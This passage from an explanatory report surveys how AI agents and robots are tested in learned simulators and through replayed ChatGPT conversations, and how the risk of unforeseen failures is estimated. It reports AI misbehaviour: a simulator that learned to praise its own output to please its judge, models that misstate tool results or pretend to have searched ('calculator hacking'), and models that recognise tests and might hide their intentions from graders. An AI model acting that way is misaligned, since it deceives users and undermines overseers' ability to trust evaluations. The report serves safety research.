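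During a storm in San Francisco in November, water spouted from manholes and flooded two lanes of Oak Street. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes still open to other drivers (Barmann, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*, 2026). Several of the company's cars caused jams that day, and Waymo suspended the service (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Blocking a lane is a less serious mistake than driving into deep water. But the car would have received a perfect score on a harm test that penalised only driving into water, even if it had delayed an ambulance.

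### Robots tested in generated video

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) compares a learned simulator with reality in more than 1,600 trials of a two-armed robot. Google DeepMind took Veo, a model that generates video from text, and trained it further on recordings of robots. Given the current view from four cameras and a series of planned arm positions, the model predicted what the cameras would show next. The robot's policy chose its next movements from the predicted images, the model predicted again, and the cycle continued for eight seconds. A person then watched the video and decided whether the robot had completed its task.

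The researchers first tested eight versions of the policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, using familiar tasks such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box. The simulator ranked the versions accurately. Its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones but were too low.

They then tested conditions absent from the policies' training. An image-editing model changed the opening picture by laying a coloured cloth on the table, adding an unfamiliar soft toy or replacing the object the robot had to pick up. The researchers built matching scenes on real tables. For the policy that did best on familiar tasks, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86, where 1 would be perfect, although there were only a handful of conditions to compare. The simulator correctly predicted that a toy on the table would affect success least and an unfamiliar object most.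 The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the simulated robot reached for a banana, an object from its training.

For safety tests, the team generated scenes that each paired a hazard, such as a knife, a hot object or a full glass, with a request that the robot could carry out safely or dangerously. In one scene, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!", and its simulated gripper touched a person's hand. In another, it was asked to close a laptop and shut the lid on a pair of scissors. When the researchers recreated these scenes with real props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe ways.

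A hand-written simulator would have needed digital models of the scissors, the laptop and the hand. Here the researchers only had to edit a picture, and they found the fault without putting anyone at risk. But they still started from a list of familiar kinds of hazard. In the laptop scene, they also recognised the danger because they already knew what scissors can do to a screen, so the video did not have to show the damage accurately.

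The tests with props confirmed some of the simulator's warnings but could not show how many dangers it had missed. To measure that, the researchers would also have had to test scenes that looked safe in the video. Sohail and colleagues' rover tests had measured how many real failures a simulator missed, but Choromanski and colleagues gave no comparable figure for unsafe behaviour.

Designers also can't use an accurate ranking of policies to judge whether the best one is safe enough. The simulator underestimated success at ordinary tasks, but it could still underestimate injuries, because a robot can hurt someone while completing its task.

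Choromanski and colleagues report that the model struggles when the robot touches things, especially small ones. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. They left generating consistent video from several cameras for a minute or more to later work. These weaknesses matter in the warehouse, where the worst accidents begin when a robot grips something and may take minutes to harm anyone.

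The tests also used Google models at almost every stage, to screen the dangerous scenes, edit the pictures, generate the video and control the robot. Wang and colleagues argue that a simulated evaluation is weaker evidence when the simulator is not independent enough of the system it tests. If the training data for all these models lacked the same hazard, the robot might mishandle it and the simulator might fail to show the result. The real trials are the best protection against such a shared gap, but they cover only the scenes the researchers rebuilt.

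### Language models that play the software

An agent can do harm through software alone. When it calls a tool, such as a program that sends email or changes a database, the call may alter things the agent cannot see. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) therefore recommends that such agents use a world model to predict a call's outcome before making it.

ToolEmu, an early system of this kind from 2023, tests agents with high-stakes tools without requiring a working copy of each one. A language model reads a description of a tool and writes the reply that the tool might give to the agent's request. A second language model then judges whether the agent has done something dangerous. Human reviewers checked a sample of the failures and judged most of them realistic. The rest arose because a model that can simulate any tool can also make up behaviour that no real tool would show.

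ToolEmu relied on a general-purpose model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes models that Alibaba's Qwen Team trained specifically to simulate software environments and released in June 2026. The training data included more than 10 million recorded interactions with seven kinds of environment, including command lines, search engines, web browsers and phones. Users can tell the models what conditions to simulate. In one example, the instructions describe a computer with only two gigabytes of free disk space. The model then has to simulate a large download that finishes normally but fails during unpacking, after which the disk shows as full.

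To test the models, the team recorded how real software had responded to agents and asked each model to predict the responses. Another language model compared 2,170 predictions with the recordings and rated them for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model received an average rating of 58.71 out of 100, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 58.25. Ratings were lowest for factual accuracy. Search engines were the hardest to imitate, with a best score of 37.82.

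The rating rules are sensible for general use but lenient where safety is concerned. The output of a calculation has to match exactly, but a prediction about files that existed before the agent started work only has to be plausible and correctly formatted, because no model could know what a particular computer contained. A simulated inbox of believable messages could therefore score well without containing the one message whose deletion would be a disaster. The designers have to include that message in the description of the starting state.

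Training agents in these simulated environments improved their performance, but the gains depended on such descriptions. On Tool Decathlon, a test with 32 real software applications, an agent's success rate fell slightly after plain simulated training, from 32.4 to 31.5 per cent. It rose to 36.1 per cent when the simulator's instructions specified the hidden state and the faults to introduce, such as occasional errors, missing results or batches of work that only partly succeeded. The Qwen Team concluded that without a sufficiently detailed starting state, the simulation becomes less faithful and the benefits shrink. A learned simulator reduces the work of programming each problem, but people still have to choose which problems an agent will practise on.

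Simulated training can also teach habits that suit only the simulator. The team built fictional worlds for agents to search, partly because a model that imitates a real search engine might give them false facts they would later treat as true. The simulated search results deliberately held back part of each answer. This training raised the number of full web pages agents opened per task from 2.5 to about four, while training on a real search engine lowered it to about 1.5, because real results often contained enough information. The extra checking helped, and the agents trained in simulation scored 50.3 on a test of real searches, against 45.6 for the others. But the same process could teach a bad habit. If a simulated database always restored deleted records, for example, an agent might learn to delete them freely.

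One problem in training the simulator could hide danger directly. The training rewarded predictions that a judging model rated highly, and the simulator learned to add self-praise to its output, such as a claim that an operation had "completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". The team countered this with automatic checks of some outputs, tighter judging rules and a stricter separation of the prediction from the rest of the text. If they had not noticed the problem, agents could have practised in a world that reported success whatever they did. False reports of success in a hand-written simulator usually come from programming mistakes, but these came from the way the simulator learned.

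A later paper, *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), tries to make simulated software keep better track of changes by splitting the job between an agent that plays the role of the environment and a separate state tracker. It tests this approach on the Qwen Team's benchmark. Better tracking should help with consequences that appear many steps after an action, such as a file that turns out to be missing an hour after the agent using the software deleted it.

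The Qwen Team's model can imitate tasks, including sorting email, for OpenClaw, the agent involved in the accident with Summer Yue's email. If OpenClaw ran with its usual software against a simulated inbox, the model could generate thousands of messages, enough to trigger the compaction that may have removed Yue's instruction to wait. But someone would still have to ask for a very large inbox, and Yue's own test inbox was small because nobody knew that size mattered.

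### Asking people about imagined disasters

Designers need not think of every dangerous scene if a program can search a learned model for scenes and ask people about them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a method of this kind, called ReQueST. The program first learns a world model from recorded behaviour. It then makes up sequences of events, and a user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A neural network learns from the labels to predict how the user would rate other steps. An agent acts only after this training, using the world model to plan ahead and the learned ratings to choose between plans.

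The program looks for four kinds of sequence. Some are sequences on which several copies of the rating network disagree, so a label will teach them most. Others are ones that the network rates very highly, which can expose mistakes that an agent would exploit, or very poorly, which supply examples of danger. The remainder are simply unlike anything the user has labelled. In each case, the program searches for the sequence τ that maximises

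J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful the sequence would be and p is its probability under the world model. The number λ sets how much realism counts. If λ is above zero, a sequence with p = 0 has a score of minus infinity, and the user will never see it. If λ is zero, the program can propose things that the world model considers impossible.

This choice decided the result in one experiment, in which an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. Reddy and colleagues designed the task so that a strictly realistic search should fail. They set λ to zero, which let ReQueST query any position in the square, whether or not the agent could have reached it from where it started. During training the agent started near the goal, so methods that learned only from its real movements rarely encountered the trap. When the agent later started near the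 trap, it failed 75 per cent of the time with those methods. With ReQueST it never entered the trap, and the rating network identified every unsafe position.

In a car-racing game, requiring strict realism worked best. Without that requirement, a model that generates images can produce pictures that a user cannot interpret, and labels on meaningless pictures are useless for training the network. This problem doesn't arise in a square with two coordinates, because every point in it is a real position. For a warehouse, designers would have to find a level of realism that allows unfamiliar accidents but excludes nonsense, and they could not tell from the model alone which of its improbable scenes were possible.

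ReQueST also moves some of the danger to an earlier stage. The world model needs data, which in these experiments came from agents acting at random, and such agents may reach unsafe states. Reddy and colleagues suggest using demonstrations by careful experts or records of past failures instead. But careful experts seldom cause the accidents that the model most needs to represent. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) acknowledges that a suitable model can be hard to obtain for visual settings with complex dynamics. The users in its experiments were also simulated, and a program with access to the right answers supplied their labels. The 2022 experiments in 3D environments tested ReQueST with real people.

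### Invented dangers and missing ones

A world model steered by words can attempt tests that a hand-written simulator cannot run. The hand-written warehouse program could not simulate a leaking can, but a video model could try. The video might show workers coughing and backing away. It might instead show people walking past a crumpled box, because the vapour is invisible and most boxes in the training videos were harmless.

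In testing, missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. If the model shows a false danger, the designers can check it by puncturing a can in a ventilated laboratory or reading the accident reports from New Jersey, and lose perhaps a day. If it leaves out a real one, nothing in the video prompts them to check. It therefore makes sense to accept many false alarms in return for a few real discoveries, as long as people have time to investigate them.

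A world model's invented events are riskier in training, because an agent learns from them before anyone reviews them. The agent may learn to avoid harmless things, which makes it less useful. It may also learn to count on lucky escapes, since a model that can make an object appear from nowhere could also make a person vanish just before a collision, and the agent would then have no reason to brake.

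How much a learned simulator adds depends largely on whether its data include the consequences of dangerous actions. A company's own driving records contain few crashes, just as flight-test records contained few full stalls. Public videos may be a better source, since people film and share floods, fires and collisions. These videos help with sudden, visible harm, but they help much less when a robot crushes a box of medicine and a patient across town misses a dose, because no single video is likely to show both events.

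## Can the risk of unforeseen failures be measured before release?

Designers who cannot list every danger can still try to estimate how often an unlisted one will occur. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the chance that the next animal they trap will belong to a species they have not yet recorded. Two short formulas give an answer from test runs alone, one for testers who have seen no failures and one for testers who have seen several kinds.

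### Estimates from test runs

If a failure has the same probability p in every run and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n, so testers who see no failure in n runs can be 95 per cent confident that p is below about 3/n. This result is called the rule of three. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper limit on p is about three in 10,000.

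Drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the absence of a side effect does not show that a drug is free of it. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver damage, up to one patient in 1,000 might still suffer it. In a busy system, even a very low accident rate can mean frequent accidents. If a million test grips cause no accident, the true rate could still be three in a million. At that rate, a hundred warehouse robots that make 50,000 grips a day between them would have about one accident a week.

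The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next test run will reveal a new kind of failure as f/n, where f is the number of kinds seen exactly once in n runs. If 5,000 runs reveal 40 kinds of failure, 15 of them only once, the estimate is 15/5,000, or 0.3 per cent. Each of those 15 runs would have revealed a new kind of failure if it had come last, so their share of all runs indicates how often a further run will reveal one. Alan Turing devised the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and Böhme applied it to software testing in *STADS* (2018).

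The estimate can be far off when n is small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any mixture of common and rare kinds. With probability at least 1 − c, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/c)/n)

of the true chance. For 5,000 runs and 95 per cent confidence, that margin is about 7 percentage points, more than 20 times the estimate itself. Reducing it to a tenth of a percentage point would take about 26 million runs. The typical error is smaller, because the guarantee has to cover the worst case.

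The answer also depends on how finely accidents are divided into kinds. If the warehouse team files every accident under "collision", it will soon stop seeing new kinds, and if it treats every dent as different, nearly every accident will be new. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports a similar effect in recordings from wearable motion sensors. The paper divides the data into 14 activities, then into 44 kinds of situation by adding the sensor's tilt, then into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. The share of situations with too few examples rose each time, although the data were the same. In a still finer division, about 95 per cent of expected use fell into kinds with fewer than five examples. Merging kinds can only make coverage look better, so a coarse list understates what is missing.

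Testers can also mislead themselves by checking the estimate after every run and stopping as soon as it looks good, because each check is another chance to be lucky. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces a limit that remains valid however often testers check. The method works like a series of bets against the claim that new kinds of failure are still common. The gambler gains money on each run without a new kind of failure and loses money on each run with one. For 95 per cent confidence, testing stops when the money reaches 20 times the original stake, because there is at most a 5 per cent chance of winning that much while the claim is still true.

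Li and colleagues tried this on records of people working with AI coding agents. On average, they needed 3,045 sessions to establish that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session was below 10 per cent. They needed so many sessions for such a weak assurance partly because they had sorted at most about a thousand failed sessions into 538 kinds, so many kinds had only one or two examples. The method can correct for differences between test tasks and real ones, but only if testers know how much more or less often each task occurs in real use than in testing. It cannot correct for tasks that occur in real use but never in testing.

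Neither formula accounts for how bad a failure is. Li and colleagues concede that no sampling method can set an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen events if a single event can do unlimited harm, because that event might be too rare to appear in any sample.

Both formulas also estimate risk only for the process that produced the runs. If the warehouse designers simulate ten million hard grips and see no gas, the rule of three puts the chance of a release below three in ten million. That limit is correct for simulated parcels, but the real rate in the earlier example was one in a million, more than three times as high. A Good–Turing estimate from the same runs would approach zero as the simulator ran out of new kinds of accident, even though none of them involved the vapour. Real grips would provide evidence about the vapour, but the designers would need three million without a release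 to show that the rate was below one in a million, and any of them might puncture a can.

### Unknown hazards on the road

Carmakers accept some of that risk. The international standard ISO 21448 covers driving systems that can cause harm without any part breaking, such as when a camera mistakes a shadow for an obstacle. It sorts traffic scenarios into four classes by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The goal is to shrink the class of unknown hazardous scenarios, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of testing methods.

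*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that the standard requires engineers to evaluate known hazards explicitly and to show by statistical testing that the remaining risk from unknown hazards is low enough. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) describes how companies must keep looking for hazards after release, while the cars are in use, and repeat the safety process with what they find.

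Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking. A car that brakes for no reason can cause the driver behind to hit it. The company first chooses an acceptable rate A, based on how often human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Test cars then have to cover a distance of

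−ln(α)/A

without a single unwarranted stop, where α is the largest acceptable chance that an inadequate system passes. At α = 0.05 the distance is about 3/A, which is the rule of three with kilometres in place of runs. If the acceptable rate were one in a million kilometres, the cars would have to drive three million kilometres. The standard's own example settles for 67 per cent confidence, which would reduce the distance to about 1.1 million.

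If the car brakes wrongly even once, it fails the test. The company can't keep driving until the average improves, because the extra distance would give a bad system another chance to pass by luck. The distance also counts only if the routes cover the situations the cars will meet in use, so a million kilometres on dry motorways would be little evidence of how they handle floods.

ISO 21448 recommends looking for unknown hazards by exploring real roads and running long tests with fleets of cars. These tests can expose causes that engineers haven't modelled, because real roads contain them even if no engineer has thought of them. The tests are also expensive. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce the driving and found that none could fully replace it. For instance, a company can replay recorded sensor data through new software, but if it changes or moves the camera, the old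 recordings no longer show what the new setup would have recorded.

Another way to reduce the driving needed is to make danger more common in simulated traffic. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a traffic model from recordings of ordinary driving, raise the frequency of dangerous manoeuvres, then correct the results for the increase. If another car cuts in dangerously in one encounter in 10,000, and the simulator raises that to one in ten, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. The method can find failures that nobody had listed and estimate how often they would happen. But it cannot find failures that depend on a manoeuvre the traffic model cannot produce, because multiplying a frequency of zero still gives zero.

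### Replaying real conversations

Companies that run chatbots have a large supply of real situations they can reuse without endangering anyone. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method called deployment simulation, which OpenAI published in June 2026. The method takes a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a message from the user, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. The user's side is a recording, so nobody has to program a simulated person.

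An automated audit then searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on the company's list. The team adds any new kind to the list and uses another language model to count how often each kind occurs. Those rates serve as forecasts for the released model. After release, the team repeats the count on real conversations to see how accurate the forecasts were.

The warehouse simulator could include a crouching worker only if someone thought of one, whereas a replay can include a strange request simply because a user once made it. Williams and colleagues argue that coverage in a replay therefore depends largely on sample size, and separately on whether the audit recognises misbehaviour when it occurs. More computing can increase the sample size, but recognising misbehaviour raises the same problem as the harm test.

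The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. The researchers removed identifying information and left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, the company's coding agent. The main results therefore concern chat, where a bad reply usually does harm only if a person acts on it.

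### How accurate the forecasts were

The replays were good at predicting the direction of large changes. The study covered nine kinds of forbidden content, such as hate and graphic violence, across three releases. In 13 cases the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the replays predicted the direction correctly in 12. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, were right in seven. The replays were wrong about sexual content in GPT-5.2, which they predicted would become less common. It rose from 53 to 89 cases per 100,000 replies.

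Predicting exact rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across all the releases was off by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the replay forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. The replay forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20, but their average score was no better. If neither method had an advantage, a result at least this favourable to the replays would occur by chance about 66 per cent of the time.

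The researchers explain that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which favors a forecast of no change. Among the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were closer than that forecast for eight. One of these was lying about tools, in which the model invents or misstates the results of a search or another program. Its rate rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, and the replays had predicted 198. A forecast of no change cannot warn of such a rise, so the replays are more useful before a release than a tie on average suggests.

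The largest error was also in the dangerous direction, an underestimate. In what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The no-change forecast, at 11, was much closer. Of the 20 forecasts, 12 were too low and seven were too high.

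To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The users' messages were therefore ones written to the same model, so any remaining difference came from the way the replays ran. The sample of conversations proved adequate, and most of the largest errors came from flaws in the copy of the system around the model. With a perfect copy, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main flaw was that the replays generated text through different software from the live service, and they have since corrected this.

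Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replays can reveal unexpected behaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI did not know about it before that release. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour. The new model produced it in response to ordinary requests, so the original conversations did not need to contain it. But this is a single case of a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

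### A test for new kinds of misbehaviour

A fairer test is to commit to a prediction in advance. Williams and colleagues publicly registered three hypotheses before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they improved the replays and revised their forecasts before anyone on the team had seen the real results. One hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in more than about one in 35,000 of GPT-5.4's replies. They audited about 700,000 real conversations after the release and found no new kind.

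With no sightings in 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would put the limit for any one kind of failure at about one in 230,000. The researchers' limit is almost seven times as high because they allowed for up to ten new kinds, and because an audit that reads so many replies may overlook something that happens once or twice. They assumed only that the audit would never miss a kind that occurred at least ten times, and they have little evidence for this beyond its success with calculator hacking.

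Whether one in 35,000 is rare depends on how many people use the model. In a service that sent 100 million replies a day, a behaviour just below that limit could occur almost 2,900 times a day. That would be far too often for a catastrophe, though for most of the behaviours on OpenAI's list, such as needless requests for confirmation, it would only be a nuisance.

The forecasts and the later checks also rely on counts from the same grading model. If it fails to recognise some kind of harm, it will miss that harm both before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate. To detect deception, the graders often rely on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less openly or learn to hide their intentions.

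### Models that recognise a test

The crouching worker and the leaking can are differences in the surroundings. A language model can also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass any number of runs, and the rule of three would then bound its failure rate only under test conditions.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 5.1 per cent of replays as tests. It also labelled between 99 and 100 per cent of ordinary tests as tests; these included coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. The model relied mostly on obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

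A model that can recognise a test may not act on that ability, so the researchers also searched the model's written reasoning. In 27 per cent of tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 explicitly considered that someone might be evaluating its alignment, compared with 0.018 per cent of real conversations and 0.007 per cent of replays. The replays were an easy case, however, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. An unreleased model has to continue conversations containing another model's replies, and a capable one might notice that it did not write them.

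### Replaying agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can act. A coding agent may call hundreds of tools in one job, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would risk causing the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, as in ToolEmu, and tried the method on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

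The researchers measured realism by showing GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same job and asking which was real. At first it picked the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. They then gave the tool simulator the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

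That shows only that GPT-5.4 could not tell the simulated results from real ones, not that they were correct. GPT-5.4 also simulated the tools, so as the judge it may have missed mistakes it made as the simulator. The stronger evidence is that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often when it replayed its own sessions with simulated tools as it had in real use. But the record of the original session helps the simulator less when a new model acts differently from the old one. If the new model is the first to try deleting a database, for example, the simulator has no record of the result.

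Outside researchers have even less data to work with. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024 in place of OpenAI's private ones. Most predictions for ordinary chat were still useful. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others, probably because the old conversations contain so little agentic work.

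### What the replays cannot reach

OpenAI does not expect its replays to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and recommends using them alongside deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing it. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once would require 30 million, and the audit would still have to detect it. They suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, much as Liu and colleagues do with traffic.

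Replaying old conversations would not test new abilities that those conversations never call on. People stop asking for things a model cannot do, and they start asking when a later one can. Suppose a new model is the first that can make payments from a user's bank account. The recorded conversations contain no requests to pay a bill, and none in which a forged invoice might trick the model into paying a criminal. A million replays without a failure would put the failure rate for the old requests below about three in a million, but they would give no upper bound on how often the model sends money to the wrong person.

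## What if the domain has no adequate simulator?

The designers of an agent that pays bills have no recorded payments to replay, so they could simulate a bank instead. The bank would be fairly easy to write, because real banks already run on software with fixed rules. Criminals would be much harder to simulate, because real ones would send various forged invoices, find out which the agent paid, and send more like those.

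No simulator is exact, so it can only be adequate for a purpose. For safety, it has to contain the causes that could produce a catastrophe, and its runs have to cover the situations in which those causes operate. It also has to follow the consequences of an action until the harm appears, and its harm test has to detect that harm. The invented warehouse simulator falls short of all four requirements, but its designers could give the parcels contents, make some workers crouch, and check each change against a real warehouse. Such repairs are much harder where people adapt to the agent, harm takes months to appear, rules change, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

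A simulator's other errors also matter more when it has to follow consequences for longer. Suppose an agent acts once a minute and the harm appears six months later, after about 263,000 steps. At the discount factor used earlier, 0.99, that loss has practically no influence on training. The factor has to be about 0.9999974 for the loss to count half as much as an immediate one. If the simulator error is still one in a million, this change raises the simulation lemma's limit on the error in a policy's value from 0.01 per cent to 38 per cent of the highest possible total. Designers who want an agent to take account of late effects therefore need a far more accurate simulator, in domains where accuracy is hardest to achieve.

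### An agent on the open internet

An agent with a web browser can come across anything published online, including pages written to mislead it. A copy of a shopping site reproduces the buttons and prices but leaves out the fraudsters, who change their methods when the old ones stop working. Harm can also spread beyond the site where it began. If the agent posts a false accusation, other people may copy it before anyone takes it down, and the victim may lose a job months later. The harm test is also open to dispute, since a harsh but accurate review could ruin a small restaurant.

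People who build tests for agents usually narrow the problem to a few tools and a short exchange. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, did this for 12 language models. They started from five dimensions of risk:

- misunderstanding what the user wants;
- pursuing the wrong goal or ignoring side effects;
- becoming unreliable when information is misleading or a task is long;
- failing to respond properly to monitoring, interruption or correction;
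- exceeding the authority the agent has been given.

They divided these dimensions into 16 narrower kinds of failure. For each kind, experts wrote seven scenarios and GPT-5.4 generated 100 more, of which a filter kept 60, for a total of 1,072 across all kinds. GPT-5.4 also wrote the simulated tools, played a user who pressed the agent to cut corners, and judged the results. On average it labelled 47.1 per cent of runs unsafe. The rate was below 10 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 and above 80 per cent for Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024.

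This method can produce many examples of the 16 kinds of failure, but it has no step for discovering new kinds. Jia and colleagues concede that their scenarios cannot cover every failure possible in real use. They add that a simulated environment cannot fully reproduce ambiguous surroundings, unreliable tools or the tension between finishing a task and staying safe, so real-world tests remain necessary.

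Two of their checks show that the results depend on the length of a run and on the harm test. The main runs lasted at most four exchanges. When the researchers allowed ten exchanges in a set of 180 scenarios, the share of unsafe runs rose from 43.3 to 49.4 per cent. For failures that build up over a long task, it rose from 62.9 to 80 per cent. A failure can go unseen in a short run, as it did in Summer Yue's small test inbox, and even ten exchanges would not show an effect that takes months.

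In the other check, pairs of people read records of the same runs and used the same guidelines to label each run safe or unsafe. They agreed on 80 per cent of the runs, although each record came with a statement of what the agent was not allowed to do. Agents on the open internet often have no such statement.

### An organisation or a market

Suppose the owners of the warehouse let an agent manage the whole business, including pay. The agent offers each team a bonus for every month without a reported injury. The bonus looks harmless in a simulator where workers report every injury. But real workers may stop reporting minor injuries so their colleagues don't lose the bonus, and an untreated back strain could become a permanent disability. The owners and the workers may also disagree about whether a faster pace of work is harmful, and a new safety law could settle the question halfway through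 the year. *Static Sandboxes Are Inadequate* (2025) argues that current simulations of groups often don't account for this kind of adaptation, in which people and their surroundings change each other.

Markets add the problem that an agent's own trades move prices. A test on last year's recorded prices misses this effect, because those prices stay the same however many shares the agent sells. Suppose the agent sells whenever a share falls by 2 per cent, and each sale lowers the real price by 0.01 per cent. One copy does no noticeable damage, but if 500 funds use the same agent, a fall of 2 per cent sets off a further fall of about 5 per cent.

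In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) point out that reinforcement learning usually trains a single policy alone, although companies may release many copies of it. Failures that seemed independent in training can then happen all at once. They compare this with the 2007 mortgage crisis, which they attribute partly to models that assumed defaults on risky loans could not become highly correlated. Lenders who relied on those models believed they had contained the risk.

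### The closed-world argument

Lehman and colleagues trace such failures to the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. A die roll is a risk because its six outcomes have known probabilities. Unknown unknowns fall under uncertainty because nobody can give them a probability.

The standard formalism, the Markov decision process, cannot represent unknown unknowns because it fixes the possible states and the probabilities of moving between them in advance. Researchers usually assume that these probabilities are the same in the real world as in training and will stay the same. They also discount distant consequences, and they divide experience into episodes that each start afresh, so damage never carries over. A robot that strains its motors to finish slightly sooner is not penalized for the wear if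 every episode begins with new motors.

Many variants of the formalism relax one of these assumptions, for example by training the agent on a family of tasks. But a researcher still has to specify what varies and by how much, as with simulators that vary friction. Lehman and colleagues therefore argue that with such methods, the experimenter must still foresee the dangers.

They also think optimisation can make an agent more fragile, because the agent gains by treating the assumptions as true. An airliner might save a little in normal conditions by carrying only enough fuel to reach its destination. Extra fuel helps in many emergencies, including some that nobody has listed, but an agent trained only on normal flights would learn to leave it behind.

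Some economists reject Knight's distinction. Milton Friedman held that we can treat people as if they gave a numerical probability to every conceivable event. On this view, designers can keep the formalism and need only include a broad enough range of possibilities. Lehman and colleagues reply with an example from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. Before the wheel existed, anyone who could state the probability of its invention would already have invented it. The reply is convincing for events that nobody has conceived of, but people have already thought of many of the dangers that simulators omit, such as the leaking can.

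As an alternative, Lehman and colleagues look to biological evolution, which produces many different ways of living and over time eliminates those that fail. Zebra mussels from Europe, for instance, spread rapidly through North America's Great Lakes, where their ancestors had never lived. Researchers could imitate evolution by training many policies that do well in ordinary conditions, then discarding those that fail unusual tests. They could also build simulated worlds in which evolving agents keep creating new problems for one another, or have language models write new kinds of situations into the training program.

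This proposal has a problem because evolution relies on catastrophes to select for robustness. If designers release 1,000 policies and an unforeseen danger defeats 990 of them, the remaining ten may be unusually robust, but 990 accidents have happened. Filtering the policies in a simulator avoids those accidents, but it removes only the policies that fail against dangers the simulator can produce.

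Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that training on situations a language model has imagined still depends on anticipation, and that nobody has yet built a simulated world that keeps producing novelty as life on Earth has. They also accept that language models trained on very broad data are useful in many open-ended situations, even though the formalism behind them assumes a closed world.

### A whole society

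A simulator of a society would have to include millions of people who respond to the agent and to one another. The effects of a policy may take years to appear, legislators may change the rules in the meantime, and some voters may welcome a result that others consider a disaster. Researchers now use language models to simulate these people, because the models are trained on a vast amount of human writing.

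*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) finds that a simulation of people can match real responses well and still misestimate the effect of an intervention. Simulated people also tend to vary less than real ones, according to the review *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025).

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model that shows why differences between people matter. Each of 100 people in a crowd will join a riot once a certain number of others have joined. If each person has a different number, from 0 to 99, one person starts, a second follows, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If everyone instead has the average number, about 50, nobody starts. A simulator that gave everyone the average would therefore predict no riot in the first crowd.

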